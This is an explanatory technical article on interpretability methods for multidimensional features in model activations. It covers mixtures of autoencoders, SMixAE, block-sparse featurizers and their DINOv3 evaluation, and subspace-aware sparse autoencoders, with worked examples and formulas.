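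A region can also be useful without isolating a feature. Its mean is typical of activations in some kind of context, so moving an activation toward it may bring in several properties that normally go together. This might explain why MFAs did well at expressing a concept. But the move also weakens information it wasn't meant to change, which could be one reason for the lower fluency. For example, moving (1, 0, 1, 0) halfway to a mean at (0, 1, 0, 0) turns the first feature from 0 to 45 degrees but also halves the second.

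Unfamiliar combinations of features are a problem for any use of an MFA. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that an activation unlike the training data may be assigned to the nearest region even if no region fits it, and that adding components doesn't guarantee a better fit for such activations. An additive dictionary can represent a new combination if it has learned each feature. Fel and colleagues found that an MFA's subspaces recover known shapes much better when one adds their contributions instead of averaging them, but adding them abandons the assumption, used in training, that each activation comes from a single component.

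## SMixAE: a sparse mixture of small autoencoders

SMixAE, a sparse mixture of autoencoders, also uses small multidimensional units, but it adds the outputs of several units instead of assigning each activation to one region. Francel proposed it in *SMixAE: Towards Unsupervised Manifold Discovery in Language Models* (2026). Researchers had earlier combined small autoencoders for clustering, a simpler task in which each input belongs to a single group.

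### Clustering with several autoencoders

In *Deep Unsupervised Clustering Using Mixture of Autoencoders*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017) introduced MIXAE, a model that sorts unlabelled data into groups. They assumed that each group lies on its own low-dimensional manifold, which may be curved, so they gave each group its own autoencoder. Unlike an SAE, which has more latents than its input has dimensions, each of these autoencoders compresses the input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code with a nonlinear decoder. For pictures of handwritten digits, each autoencoder compressed 784 pixels into 8 numbers.

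A separate assignment network reads the codes of all G autoencoders together and gives each autoencoder a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Training minimises

loss = average of [p₁L₁ + … + p_G L_G + αH(p)] − βH(p̄)

over each batch of inputs. L_g is the reconstruction error of autoencoder g, and p_g is its probability. H is the entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_G log p_G), which is zero when one autoencoder has all the probability and largest when all have the same. The first term is smallest when the network chooses the autoencoder with the smallest error. The second discourages indecision.

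The network could satisfy the second term by sending every input to the same autoencoder. The last term prevents this by rewarding a high entropy for p̄, the average of the probabilities over the batch. With ten autoencoders, the entropy reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, when the network uses all of them equally. Zhang and colleagues began training with large values of α and β, then kept adjusting them so that the three terms stayed roughly equal, which worked better than fixed values.

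MIXAE was tested on 70,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST), 685,071 news stories in four categories (Reuters), and 10,299 recordings of six physical activities from phone and watch sensors (HHAR). Each test used as many autoencoders as there were true categories. The table gives the percentage of inputs assigned to the right group, under the best one-to-one matching of groups to categories. DEC and VaDE are deep clustering methods that use a single autoencoder for all the data.

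| Method | MNIST | Reuters | HHAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 53.5 | 53.3 | 60.1 |
| Gaussian mixture | 53.7 | 55.8 | 60.3 |
| DEC | 84.3 | 75.6 | 79.9 |
| VaDE | 94.5 | 79.4 | 84.5 |
| MIXAE | 85.6 | 79.4 | 87.8 |

MIXAE did about as well as the best earlier method on two of the three datasets, and it started from random values, while DEC and VaDE needed pretraining. But the comparison with VaDE doesn't isolate the benefit of having several manifolds, because VaDE also uses a different kind of autoencoder, which treats the code as a random variable. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a mixture of such autoencoders might do better.

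The Reuters result shows that the balance term favors groups of equal size even when the true categories are unequal. The largest category contains 41 percent of the stories and the smallest 9 percent, and the entropy of the true shares is 1.26. MIXAE's groups had an entropy of 1.38, almost the maximum of 1.39, because training had spread stories from the largest category over the other groups. Many assignments also stayed ambiguous, with an average entropy of 0.598 per story, compared with 0.026 per digit image. The balance term would probably be more harmful in a language model, where some features are present on most tokens and others on very few.

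Zhang and colleagues also tried 20 and 30 autoencoders on the ten digits. MIXAE then split digits by style, such as upright and slanted ones or thin and round zeros. Accuracy rose, but they now labeled each group with its most common digit, and accuracy measured this way tends to rise with the number of groups. The assignments became less decisive, with two or three autoencoders sharing the probability for an image. Evidently, giving each unit a whole manifold does not prevent feature splitting when there are more units than manifolds.

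Like an MFA, MIXAE can't represent a sum of features. If two features lie on circles in perpendicular planes and the activation is (1, 0, 1, 0), each circle's autoencoder reconstructs only its own half, leaving a squared error of 1. MIXAE averages these errors, whereas an MFA averages the reconstructions. MIXAE's reconstruction loss is therefore 1 for any probabilities, compared with 0.5 for an MFA.

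Zhang and colleagues closed by suggesting a possible remedy. They compared the manifolds to the entries of a dictionary and the penalty on uncertain label assignments to a sparsity penalty. They proposed allowing several labels per input to see whether each autoencoder would learn one component of an image or a voice signal.

### How SMixAE encodes an activation

SMixAE allows several autoencoders, here called experts, to contribute to one activation. Fel and colleagues describe its architecture in an appendix to their work on block-sparse designs. It has four steps:

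1. Multiply the activation by a matrix, add an offset and apply a leaky rectifier, which keeps positive numbers as they are and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. Divide the resulting list of numbers among the G experts.
2. Reduce each expert's share to b numbers, called its bottleneck.
3. Compute the length of every bottleneck vector for a whole batch of activations, keep the longest ones and set the rest to zero.
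4. Map the remaining vectors back to activation space, first with a matrix that belongs to the expert and then with a decoder that all experts share.

In symbols, the steps are

h = LeakyReLU(Ax + a), divided into h₁, …, h_G

z_g = P_g h_g

x̂ = sum of D W_g z_g over the active experts

where P_g and W_g belong to expert g, and D is the shared decoder.

For example, suppose an expert with b = 2 represents a circle of radius 1. Its four numbers in h come from the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the circle's plane, with no offset. For the point at 60 degrees, the inner products are 0.5, 0.87, −0.5 and −0.87. A leaky rectifier with a factor of 0.01 turns them into 0.5, 0.87, −0.005 and −0.0087. If P_g subtracts the third number from the first and the fourth from the second, the bottleneck is (0.505, 0.879). This is 1.01 times the original point, and the decoder can correct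 the scale.

The expert combines what would be four latents in an ordinary SAE. Its bottleneck vector has the same length at every angle, so the length indicates that the circle is present and the direction gives the position on it. Doubling the feature's intensity doubles the length and leaves the direction unchanged. One expert can therefore cover the whole cone that a weekday circle forms when its radius varies.

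The two bottleneck coordinates, like the factors of an MFA, have no separate meaning, because W_g can undo any rotation of them. Anyone interpreting an expert should therefore plot its coordinates together and look for a shape, instead of interpreting each one separately.

The decoder in this description contains only matrices, so an expert's output lies in a flat subspace of at most b dimensions. MIXAE's decoders are nonlinear, so their outputs can follow a curve. On the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), with t spread evenly, an SMixAE expert with b = 2 can explain at most half of the variance. A nonlinear decoder could rebuild the whole curve from cos t and sin t, because these determine cos 2t and sin 2t. SMixAE would need a larger bottleneck or a second expert, and a second expert would split the curve across two units.

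### Several experts at once

Under the additive model, the word "Tuesday" in a recipe might activate separate features for weekdays, cooking and position in the sentence. MIXAE would have to represent only one of the three or learn an autoencoder for the combination.

SMixAE can keep one expert active for each feature. Suppose it has one expert for each of the two circles. The activation (0.5, 0.87, 1, 0) then gives one bottleneck vector at 60 degrees and another at 0 degrees, both with length 1.01. If the selection step keeps both, their outputs are (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which add up to the activation exactly. The lengths don't have to add up to 1, so one feature being present doesn't reduce the estimate of the other.

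The experts still compete for a limited number of places. A circle whose plane overlaps with those of stronger features may lose its place to an expert responding only to interference. Selection by length cannot detect this because it considers each expert's vector separately, without accounting for what the other experts have already explained.

SMixAE selects autoencoders by comparing the lengths of their bottleneck vectors, so it does not need a separate router like the one in the Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues. But it must compute every bottleneck vector before comparing them, so unlike a Switch SAE, it does not reduce the encoding work.

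Comparing lengths works only if the experts use similar scales. An expert could double its bottleneck coordinates and halve W_g without changing its output when active, but it would then be selected more often. The scale can also differ between directions within an expert. If the bottleneck for a circle is (cos t, 0.2 sin t) and W_g multiplies the second coordinate by 5, the reconstruction is exact, but the bottleneck vector is only a fifth as long at 90 degrees as at 0. The expert might then be active near 0 and 180 degrees and inactive in between. Fel and colleagues limit the size of the decoder blocks in one of their designs because drifting scales would otherwise corrupt the selection.

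### Choosing experts across a batch

Selecting the longest vectors across a whole batch fixes the average number of active experts but lets the number vary between activations. BatchTopK SAEs apply the same rule to individual latents.

The table shows a batch of three activations in an SMixAE with four experts and an average of k = 2. Batch selection keeps the six longest of the twelve vectors, while separate selection keeps the two longest for each activation.

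| Activation | Lengths of the bottleneck vectors | Active experts, batch selection | Active experts, separate selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1.8, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

Activation A may well contain four features, and a fixed limit of two would then lose half of them. Keeping the experts with longer vectors also tends to reduce the squared reconstruction error more. But C loses all its experts, even though two of its vectors are much longer than the other two, so its reconstruction contains no features. Selecting experts by absolute length favours activations that are large overall, which may not be the ones with the most features.

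The result for C also depends on the other activations in the batch. If a second copy of C replaced A, the six longest vectors would have lengths 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and each copy of C would have two active experts. The same token in the same text could therefore have different features in different batches, which makes a single activation harder to explain. A fixed cutoff, estimated from many batches, would remove this dependence while still allowing the number of active experts to vary. However, C would have no active experts if the cutoff were above 0.9.

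Fel and colleagues select blocks separately for each activation in their own designs and leave batch selection to future work. Batch selection would help little on their synthetic data, because every activation contains exactly four features, all scaled to the same average size. It could help more on text, where the number of features presumably varies.

### Signed coordinates and the rectifier

Two ordinary latents can represent only the angles between their directions, because their coefficients can't be negative. Fel and colleagues argue that applying a ReLU to a block's coordinates likewise confines the block to a cone, and that nothing in the additive model justifies this restriction. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a blog post on the same work, Fel, Kowal and Byun add that removing the ReLU mattered in every block-sparse method they built.

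The argument applies less directly to SMixAE, which has its rectifier before the bottleneck. P_g can subtract one number from another, so bottleneck coordinates can be negative even if every entry of h is positive. The leaky rectifier also retains a trace of negative inputs. In the earlier example the expert recovered the whole circle, and the reason is a simple identity. For a leaky rectifier with factor s,

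LeakyReLU(t) − LeakyReLU(−t) = (1 + s)t

An expert whose share of h has at least 2b numbers can therefore compute any b signed coordinates exactly, despite the rectifier, by pairing each direction with its opposite. However, the expert has to learn these pairs during training.

Other solutions can leave part of the circle uncovered. Suppose the expert has only two numbers in h, from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and passes them on unchanged. The point at 0 degrees gives a vector of length 1, but the point at 180 degrees gives (−0.01, 0). The decoder could in principle scale this back up, but a vector of length 0.01 has almost no chance of being selected. Other experts would then have to cover that part of the circle.

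Three directions cover every angle, but unevenly. If they are 120 degrees apart and P_g sums them, weighted by the rectified numbers, the bottleneck vector has a length of about 1 along each direction and about 0.51 halfway between two of them. With a cutoff of 0.75, the expert would be active on three separate arcs, so the selection of experts would fragment the circle again.

The rectifier's benefit is also unclear, since the selection of experts already provides the nonlinearity that superposition requires. A rectifier with a negative offset could suppress weak interference before it reaches the bottleneck, but it would also shrink the feature's own signal.

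According to Fel and colleagues, Francel had already noted that SMixAE fails on synthetic sums of known manifolds. They improved its recovery by removing the rectifier and selecting experts separately for each activation, but they report only the combined effect, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

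## Block-sparse featurizers: sparsity over groups of directions

Without its rectifier, SMixAE has only linear maps between the activation and the bottleneck, which are equivalent to a single linear map. If it also selects experts separately for each activation, it reduces to a linear encoder that gives each unit b signed coordinates, a selection rule that keeps the k longest codes, and a linear decoder that adds up their contributions. Fel and colleagues call this kind of design a block-sparse featurizer (BSF). They derived it from an assumption about the data and built three variants. The idea of switching coefficients on and off in groups is much older, and vision researchers, statisticians and engineers used it for different reasons.

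### Earlier uses of groups

In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) learned groups of image filters using independent subspace analysis. This method computes the length of an image's projection onto each group's subspace and makes these lengths as independent of one another as possible. The lengths behave like complex cells in the visual cortex, which signal an edge of a certain orientation but not its phase, the exact position of its light and dark parts. For example, if two filters with the same orientation respond with cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the phase, the length of the pair is 1 at every phase. Such models keep only the length, while a BSF also keeps the phase.

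Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied regressions in which one variable needs several coefficients. Blood type, for example, has four categories and takes three coefficients. The lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, may keep one of the three and drop the others, and its choice depends on how the statistician codes the categories. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin credit to earlier work by Bakin, instead minimises

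½‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(√p₁‖β₁‖ + √p₂‖β₂‖ + …)

where y is the outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and βⱼ holds the pⱼ coefficients of variable j. The penalty uses plain lengths instead of squared ones, so it can set a whole group to exactly zero. Within a group it treats all directions alike, so rotating the coordinates that code a variable doesn't change which variables the regression selects.

Knowing the groups can also make a sparse code easier to find. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, proved this for the case where the dictionary is known and only the code is missing. One of their algorithms, block orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the block that best fits the signal, refits the coefficients of all the blocks picked so far, subtracts the result and repeats. It is certain to find the right k blocks if

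k < (1 + 1/c)/2

where c is the largest cosine similarity between a direction in one block's subspace and a direction in another's. (Eldar and Bölcskei express this through the block-coherence, which is c/b.) With c = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active blocks. The corresponding guarantee for ordinary sparsity counts single coefficients. With b = 2, it covers between two and five active blocks, depending on which basis one happens to choose inside each block. In a longer treatment, Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, added a second measure, sub-coherence, for blocks whose own directions are not perpendicular.

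These guarantees cover only a few active blocks when the dictionary is large. With 4,096 three-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions, c can't be below about 0.06, so they cover at most eight active blocks. Fel and colleagues used between 8 and 64.

An autoencoder must also learn the dictionary. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) proved that gradient descent can do this if training starts close to the true dictionary, few groups are active at once, and the groups overlap little. Under these conditions, the encoder identifies the active groups in a single step, and training brings each group's directions close to the true ones but doesn't recover them exactly. The proof assumes a lower limit on the length of each active group's code, whereas comparable proofs for ordinary sparse autoencoders need limits on the individual coefficients.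 A circle would violate the limits on individual coefficients because cos t passes through zero, even though the length of (cos t, sin t) stays at 1.

In their simulation, 500 groups of two directions generated data in 950 dimensions, with three groups active at a time. The group-sparse autoencoder identified the active groups, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder did not. This was a fairly easy test of superposition, because 1,000 directions barely exceed 950 dimensions. The researchers also started training from a heavily perturbed copy of the true dictionary instead of a random one, which made the test easier. In another experiment, they trained ten groups of 16 directions on images of handwritten digits. K-means clustering of the codes matched the true digits 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.1 percent for ordinary sparse codes.

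### From a prior to a penalty

Fel and colleagues arrive at block sparsity by working out which code is most probable given an activation. They assume that the activation arises as

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G + ε

where D_g is a matrix whose b columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, z_g holds the b coordinates of block g, and ε is normal noise with variance σ² in every entry. The dictionary is fixed, and only the coordinates are unknown.

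The prior treats each block independently. With probability 1 − q the block is off and z_g = 0. With probability q it is on, and z_g is equally likely to be anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of radius R and volume V. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, with the spike at zero and the slab over the ball.

By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a code is the log of its prior plus the log of the likelihood, up to a constant. Each inactive block contributes log(1 − q) to the prior. Each active block contributes log(q/V), wherever in the ball its code lies. The likelihood contributes −‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²), where x̂ is the reconstruction. Reversing the signs and multiplying by σ² turns the search for the most probable code into the task of minimising

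½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − q)V/q)

Each active block adds a penalty of λ, whatever the values of its coordinates. For example, suppose a circle of radius 1 is present on 1 percent of activations, so that q = 0.01, b = 2 and R = 1, and let σ² = 0.01. The ball is then a disk with an area of 3.14, and λ is about 0.057. If the blocks are perpendicular to one another, switching this block on reduces the first term by half the squared length of the activation's projection onto its plane. This reduction exceeds λ when the projection is longer than √(2λ), or about 0.34. A projection of length 1 exceeds this threshold and keeps its full length, without the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

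The uniform slab is convenient, but other choices lead to similar objectives. A normal distribution adds a penalty on the squared length of active codes. A density that falls exponentially with a code's length gives the group lasso penalty.

Fel and colleagues point out that λ grows with b, because V is proportional to Rᵇ, so a feature gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. λ grows this way when R is large, but in units where R = 1, the volume peaks at five dimensions and then shrinks. The exact value of λ also depends on the units, because the derivation compares a probability (for a block that is off) with a probability density (for one that is on). The form of the penalty doesn't depend on R or the units, and in practice researchers set the number of active blocks directly.

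The prior also simplifies by giving all blocks the same probability and ignoring which features tend to occur together. It describes only the flat subspace around a feature, so nothing in the objective favours the curve itself. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong prior to apply directly to language or video, where features also have structure over time.

### Why only the length counts

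The number of active blocks depends on each z_g only through whether its length is zero. Fel and colleagues argue that any penalty on a block should likewise depend on nothing but the length. If Q is a rotation of the b coordinates, then

D_g z_g = (D_g Qᵀ)(Q z_g)

so a rotated code with a counter-rotated basis makes exactly the same contribution to the activation. The data can't distinguish the two descriptions, and a penalty that did would be responding to an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotations can carry a code to any other code of the same length, so a penalty that ignores rotation can use only the length.

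An L1 penalty on the separate coordinates fails this test because, on a circle of radius 1, it is larger for a point at 45 degrees than for a point on an axis. It would therefore favour some positions on the feature over others. For the same reason, a BSF learns the subspace as a unit rather than any particular basis for it.

### Three ways to select blocks

Minimising the objective exactly would mean comparing combinations of blocks, and there are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose 8 of 4,096. Every practical BSF therefore approximates it. Fel and colleagues use two operations that act on whole blocks. Block TopK keeps the k blocks with the longest codes and sets the others to zero. The block soft-threshold shortens every code by θ, without changing its direction, and sets codes shorter than θ to zero:

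shrink(z_g) = max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) × z_g

Suppose one block has the code (3, 4), with length 5, and another has (1, 0). Block TopK with k = 1 returns (3, 4) for the first and zero for the second. The soft-threshold with θ = 2 returns (1.8, 2.4) and zero. The first code is now too short, with length 3, but its angle is still 53 degrees. Subtracting 2 from each coordinate separately would give (1, 2), at 63 degrees, and move the feature to a different position.

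All three variants use the linear decoder x̂ = D₁z₁ + … + D_G z_G and differ in how they compute the code. In the table, D without a subscript contains the directions of all the blocks, E is a separate encoder matrix, and a is an offset.

| Variant | Code | Encoder and decoder | What limits the active blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | z = TopK(Ex + a) | Separate | Exactly k blocks |
| Grassmannian | z = TopK(γDᵀx) | Shared, with perpendicular directions in each block | Exactly k blocks |
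| Group Lasso | z = shrink(Ex + a) | Separate | A penalty of λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖) |

The Grassmannian variant is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. It learns only two things: one subspace per block, and a single scale γ. Within a block, the length of Dᵀx is the length of the activation's projection onto that block's subspace, so the encoder selects the subspaces closest to the activation.

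Block orthogonal matching pursuit chooses its first block this way, but the Grassmannian variant chooses all k at once, without subtracting anything in between. Suppose an activation contains a circle at strength 1 and a second feature, in a perpendicular plane, at strength 0.5. One block matches the circle's plane, another matches the second feature's plane, and a third overlaps with the circle's plane at a cosine of 0.9. Their codes have lengths 1, 0.5 and 0.9. With k = 2, the encoder selects the circle's block and its near-duplicate and misses the second feature. Matching pursuit would subtract the circle first, which would reduce the duplicate's code to zero. A BSF avoids this extra computation but depends on training to keep overlapping blocks from competing in this way.

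The Vanilla variant can reduce such interference by learning encoder directions that differ from its decoder directions, as an ordinary SAE can. The Group Lasso variant can do this too, and its number of active blocks can vary from one activation to the next, but it shortens every active code.

None of the variants applies a ReLU to the coordinates, because that would confine each block to a cone and make it depend on the choice of axes again, which the argument from rotation rules out. With b = 2, a block could cover only a quarter of its plane, so a circle would need four blocks. With b = 3, it could cover only an eighth of its space, and the learned basis would determine which eighth.

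A BSF with b = 1 and no ReLU differs slightly from an ordinary SAE in that its coefficients can be negative, so one latent covers both halves of a line. Fel and colleagues use this signed version as the SAE in their comparisons on real activations.

### Training

The three variants share most of their training procedure. Fel and colleagues first scale the activations to an average length of about √d and then minimise the squared reconstruction error. An auxiliary loss, adapted from the one that Gao and colleagues used against dead latents, keeps blocks from going unused. It takes the k longest codes among the blocks that the encoder did not select and trains those blocks to reconstruct the error that the selected ones left:

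loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/k)‖(x − x̂) − x̂′‖²

where x̂′ is the reconstruction from the runner-up blocks. The Group Lasso variant adds its own penalty.

In the Grassmannian variant, each gradient step pushes the directions in a block slightly away from being perpendicular. The QR decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, makes them perpendicular again. Fel and colleagues found that the drift is slow enough to correct only every 20 steps. They learn the logarithm of γ to keep γ positive, and initialise γ so that the average activation starts at the right scale.

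The Vanilla variant initializes its encoder as a scaled copy of the decoder, which prevents most dead blocks even without the auxiliary loss. It also limits the size of each decoder block to keep the codes' scales from drifting. The Group Lasso variant learns a separate threshold θ for each block. Tuning λ alone controlled sparsity poorly, so the researchers applied the penalty only while the number of active blocks was above a target. They call this a practical device that a more principled method should replace.

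Fel and colleagues write in their blog post that the principle of block sparsity matters more than the implementation. Later researchers have not settled on one variant. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses the Vanilla variant in a method that trains with object labels, because in an early comparison a single Vanilla block captured more of the information about an object than a single block from either of the other two variants.

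### How to read a block

As in SMixAE, the length of a block's code shows how strongly the feature is present, and the code's direction gives the position. One can display the length like an ordinary latent's coefficient, for example as a heatmap over image patches.

Position is harder to interpret because the coordinates have no fixed meaning. Fel and colleagues collect the block's contributions, D_g z_g, from all the activations on which it is active, and run a principal component analysis on them. For images, they use the first three components as amounts of red, green and blue, so that patches at different positions on the feature have different colours.

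For a block that represents weekdays, the length would show whether an activation refers to a weekday, and a plot of the first two or three components should show the days arranged around a circle. On an evenly filled circle, the two main components have equal variance, so even these axes are arbitrary, and the arrangement of the points is more informative than the value on any one axis. Three colours also can't show every dimension of a block that uses more than three.

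The length of the code is a reliable sign of presence only if the feature stays away from the origin. A feature that fills a disk includes points near the centre, where the code is short and the encoder is unlikely to select the block, so the feature looks absent there. In the Vanilla and Group Lasso variants, as in SMixAE, the code's length can also change with position even when the length of the block's contribution does not.

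### Counting the bits in a description

Reconstruction error can't determine how large blocks should be, because a larger block always has more freedom. On DINOv3, an image model with 768-dimensional activations, R² rose whenever Fel and colleagues increased the number of blocks, the number active at once, or the size of each block. They therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total has four parts:

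bits = log₂(number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + code + residual + dictionary/N

The first part identifies the active blocks, the second encodes their coordinates, and the third corrects the remaining error to the chosen accuracy. The fourth encodes the dictionary, which is transmitted only once, so its encoded length is divided among the N activations that use it.

Grouping can save the most in the first part. Suppose a BSF has 1,000 blocks of size 4 and activates 8 of them. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the 8, so specifying which blocks are active takes about 64 bits. For an SAE with the same 4,000 directions and the same 32 active coordinates, specifying which 32 of the 4,000 latents are active takes about 265 bits.

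The saving of about 200 bits assumes that the SAE needs 32 latents. If it tiles the eight features and uses one latent for each, specifying which 8 of the 4,000 latents are active takes only about 80 bits, and there are 8 coefficients to transmit instead of 32. The reconstruction is coarser, though, so correcting the residual takes more bits. Which code is shorter overall depends on the data.

The cost of transmitting a number depends on how much it varies compared with the error one can tolerate. For a coordinate with variance s² and a tolerated squared error of δ, Fel and colleagues count

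½ log₂(1 + s²/δ) bits

With δ = 0.2, a coordinate with variance 1 takes 1.29 bits, and one with variance 0.1 takes 0.29 bits. The researchers weight the bits for each block's coordinates by how often the block is active, and they apply the same formula to each principal direction of the residual. The dictionary usually adds few bits. Specifying a b-dimensional subspace takes b(d − b) numbers, and the researchers count ½ log₂N bits for each. With N = 100 million, 4,096 three-dimensional blocks would add only about 1.25 bits per activation.

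To decide how much error to tolerate, the researchers gradually coarsened DINOv3's activations and fed them to linear classifiers trained on the original activations. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well until R² fell below about 0.8. Depth estimation was more sensitive and needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. The researchers therefore focused on an error of 20 percent of the variance and repeated the analysis at 10, 5 and 1 percent.

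### The best block size for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained 96 versions of each variant on activations from DINOv3's final layer. The versions had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks, and block sizes from 1 to 32. They left out combinations with too many total directions or active coordinates.

For the Grassmannian variant at 20 percent error, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every number of blocks and every sparsity level. Descriptions were shortest with a block size b between 2 and 4, and smaller blocks did better as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla variant did best with b between 1 and 3, so grouping didn't always shorten the description. Fel and colleagues suggest that its separate encoder and decoder already let it spread a feature over several units. The Group Lasso variant tolerated the largest blocks but left more error to correct.

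The minima were shallow and the grid of block sizes was coarse, so Fel and colleagues regard only the direction of the effect as reliable, not any particular value of b. The plots also call for caution because they vary b while keeping the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. The number of bits needed to name the active blocks is then the same for every b, so the saving in the example of 64 and 265 bits does not affect where each minimum falls. Changing b mainly shifts the balance between a smaller residual and a longer code. A model with b = 3 in these plots also has three times as many directions as the SAE it is compared with.

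The shift towards smaller blocks partly reflects which sizes were tested. With 32,768 blocks, the limit on the total number of directions allowed only block sizes 1 to 4. The benefit of blocks was clearest for the Grassmannian variant, whose single-direction version has to use the same directions for encoding and decoding. The evidence for blocks is less clear when the baseline is an SAE with a separate encoder, which is a stronger baseline.

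### How many dimensions a block uses

The best b describes the dictionary as a whole. To measure how much of the available space each block uses, Fel and colleagues computed the stable rank of the block's codes, which is their total variance divided by their largest variance in any one direction. A block that varies in only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that varies equally in all b directions has a stable rank of b.

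The average stable rank levelled off at about 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. The researchers add in their blog post that the stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks rarely exceeded 4. They conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions, which they find unsurprising for a model of images, since images are flat projections of a three-dimensional world.

But the number depends heavily on the measure. The same study also reports the effective rank, which gives more weight to directions with little variance. For blocks of size 16, the effective rank was about ten (60 to 66 percent of the available dimensions) in the Vanilla and Grassmannian variants and less than three (about 17 percent) in the Group Lasso variant. A block can easily have a low stable rank and a high effective rank. For example, if a third of the variance lies in one direction and the rest is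 spread evenly over the other fifteen, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is about 11.5.

Most blocks seem to vary strongly in only a few directions. The ranks alone don't show whether the many weaker directions belong to the same concept, belong to other features that share the block, or are noise. A low average rank also gives little information about the spread, and some features may well need only one dimension while others need six.

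### Features that don't fit their blocks

Training may split a feature across blocks even when one block has room for all of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the Grassmannian variant on synthetic features and found that it split some of them, even with exactly as many blocks as features. Almost always, it split the feature between two blocks with nearly perpendicular subspaces.

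Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks began to specialise in the feature at about the same time, became more similar, and then moved apart. The researchers say they don't fully understand the process, but they suspect that small differences between the blocks grow because each block learns only from the activations on which it is active. Once each block covers something that the other misses, removing either one would increase the error. The two blocks would reconstruct the feature best if both were active, but the limit on active blocks discourages this.

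Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes the selection rule after an initial period of ordinary training:

1. Go through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest.
2. Skip a block if its overlap with an already selected block is above 0.1, and count a win for the selected block.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, permanently favour the one with more wins.
4. Stop when k blocks have been selected.

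Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together. Whichever block is active has to reconstruct the whole feature, so their subspaces become more similar until the overlap passes 0.5 and one block represents the feature alone. The rule reduced splitting considerably in the synthetic tests. A possible drawback is that two different features with overlapping subspaces can't both be active on the same activation, and superposition makes some overlap unavoidable.

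A block can also be too large for its feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw three-dimensional blocks that each combined up to three one-dimensional features. The natural solution is a dictionary with blocks of several sizes, but they could not get one to train properly. When blocks were selected by length, the three-dimensional ones were selected too often, since extra directions can only make a projection longer. Dividing each length by √b, much as Yuan and Lin adjusted for group size, favored smaller blocks instead, because a feature of length 1 then scores 1 in a one-dimensional block but only 0.58 in a three-dimensional one. Neither subtracting a penalty for each dimension nor replacing TopK with a learned threshold worked.

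According to their measurements, a dictionary with blocks of mixed sizes would reach a lower loss if every feature were in a suitable block. Training doesn't reach this lower loss because features settle into blocks early, and moving one later would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. For now, anyone training a BSF has to choose one size for all blocks. Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders approach the same problem with a penalty on rank.

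## Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders for language models

A subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) gives every block the same number of directions, but a penalty during training lets a block use fewer dimensions than it has room for. Dalili and Mahdavi proposed the design in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and trained it on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also proved two results about why ordinary latents split a multidimensional feature. One gives a minimum number of directions needed for an accurate reconstruction, and the other shows that an L1 penalty makes a compact solution unstable.

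### How many directions an SAE needs

Suppose a feature spans s dimensions and an SAE may use k latents at a time to reconstruct it. If k is at least s, then s perpendicular directions are enough. If k is smaller, any k latents cover only a thin slice of the feature's subspace, and the SAE needs many different combinations to cover the rest. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that keeping every error below ε takes at least

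N ≥ C(r/ε)^((s − k)/k)

directions, where r is the feature's distance from the origin and C depends on s, k and how much of the sphere the feature fills. The theorem assumes that all points lie at the same distance r and that they include every direction within some angle ρ of a central one. The error must also be smaller than r sin ρ. Coefficients may be negative, and the encoder always picks the best latents.

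For a feature that fills the whole sphere in six dimensions, with k = 1 and a tolerated error of a tenth of the radius, the constant in the proof is about 0.31 and (r/ε)⁵ is 100,000. The SAE therefore needs at least 30,800 directions, while a basis needs six. For a circle with the same k and relative error, the formula gives a lower bound of 10. The true minimum is 16, half the 32 that an ordinary SAE needs, because a latent with a signed coefficient covers two opposite arcs.

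The bound falls quickly as k rises. With k = 2, the six-dimensional feature needs at least 29 directions. With k = 3, the bound is below six, which is too low to be informative.

The exponential growth also depends on the assumption that a feature fills its subspace in all directions. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) spans four dimensions but is only a one-dimensional path on the sphere, so with k = 1 the number of directions it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, not 1/ε³.

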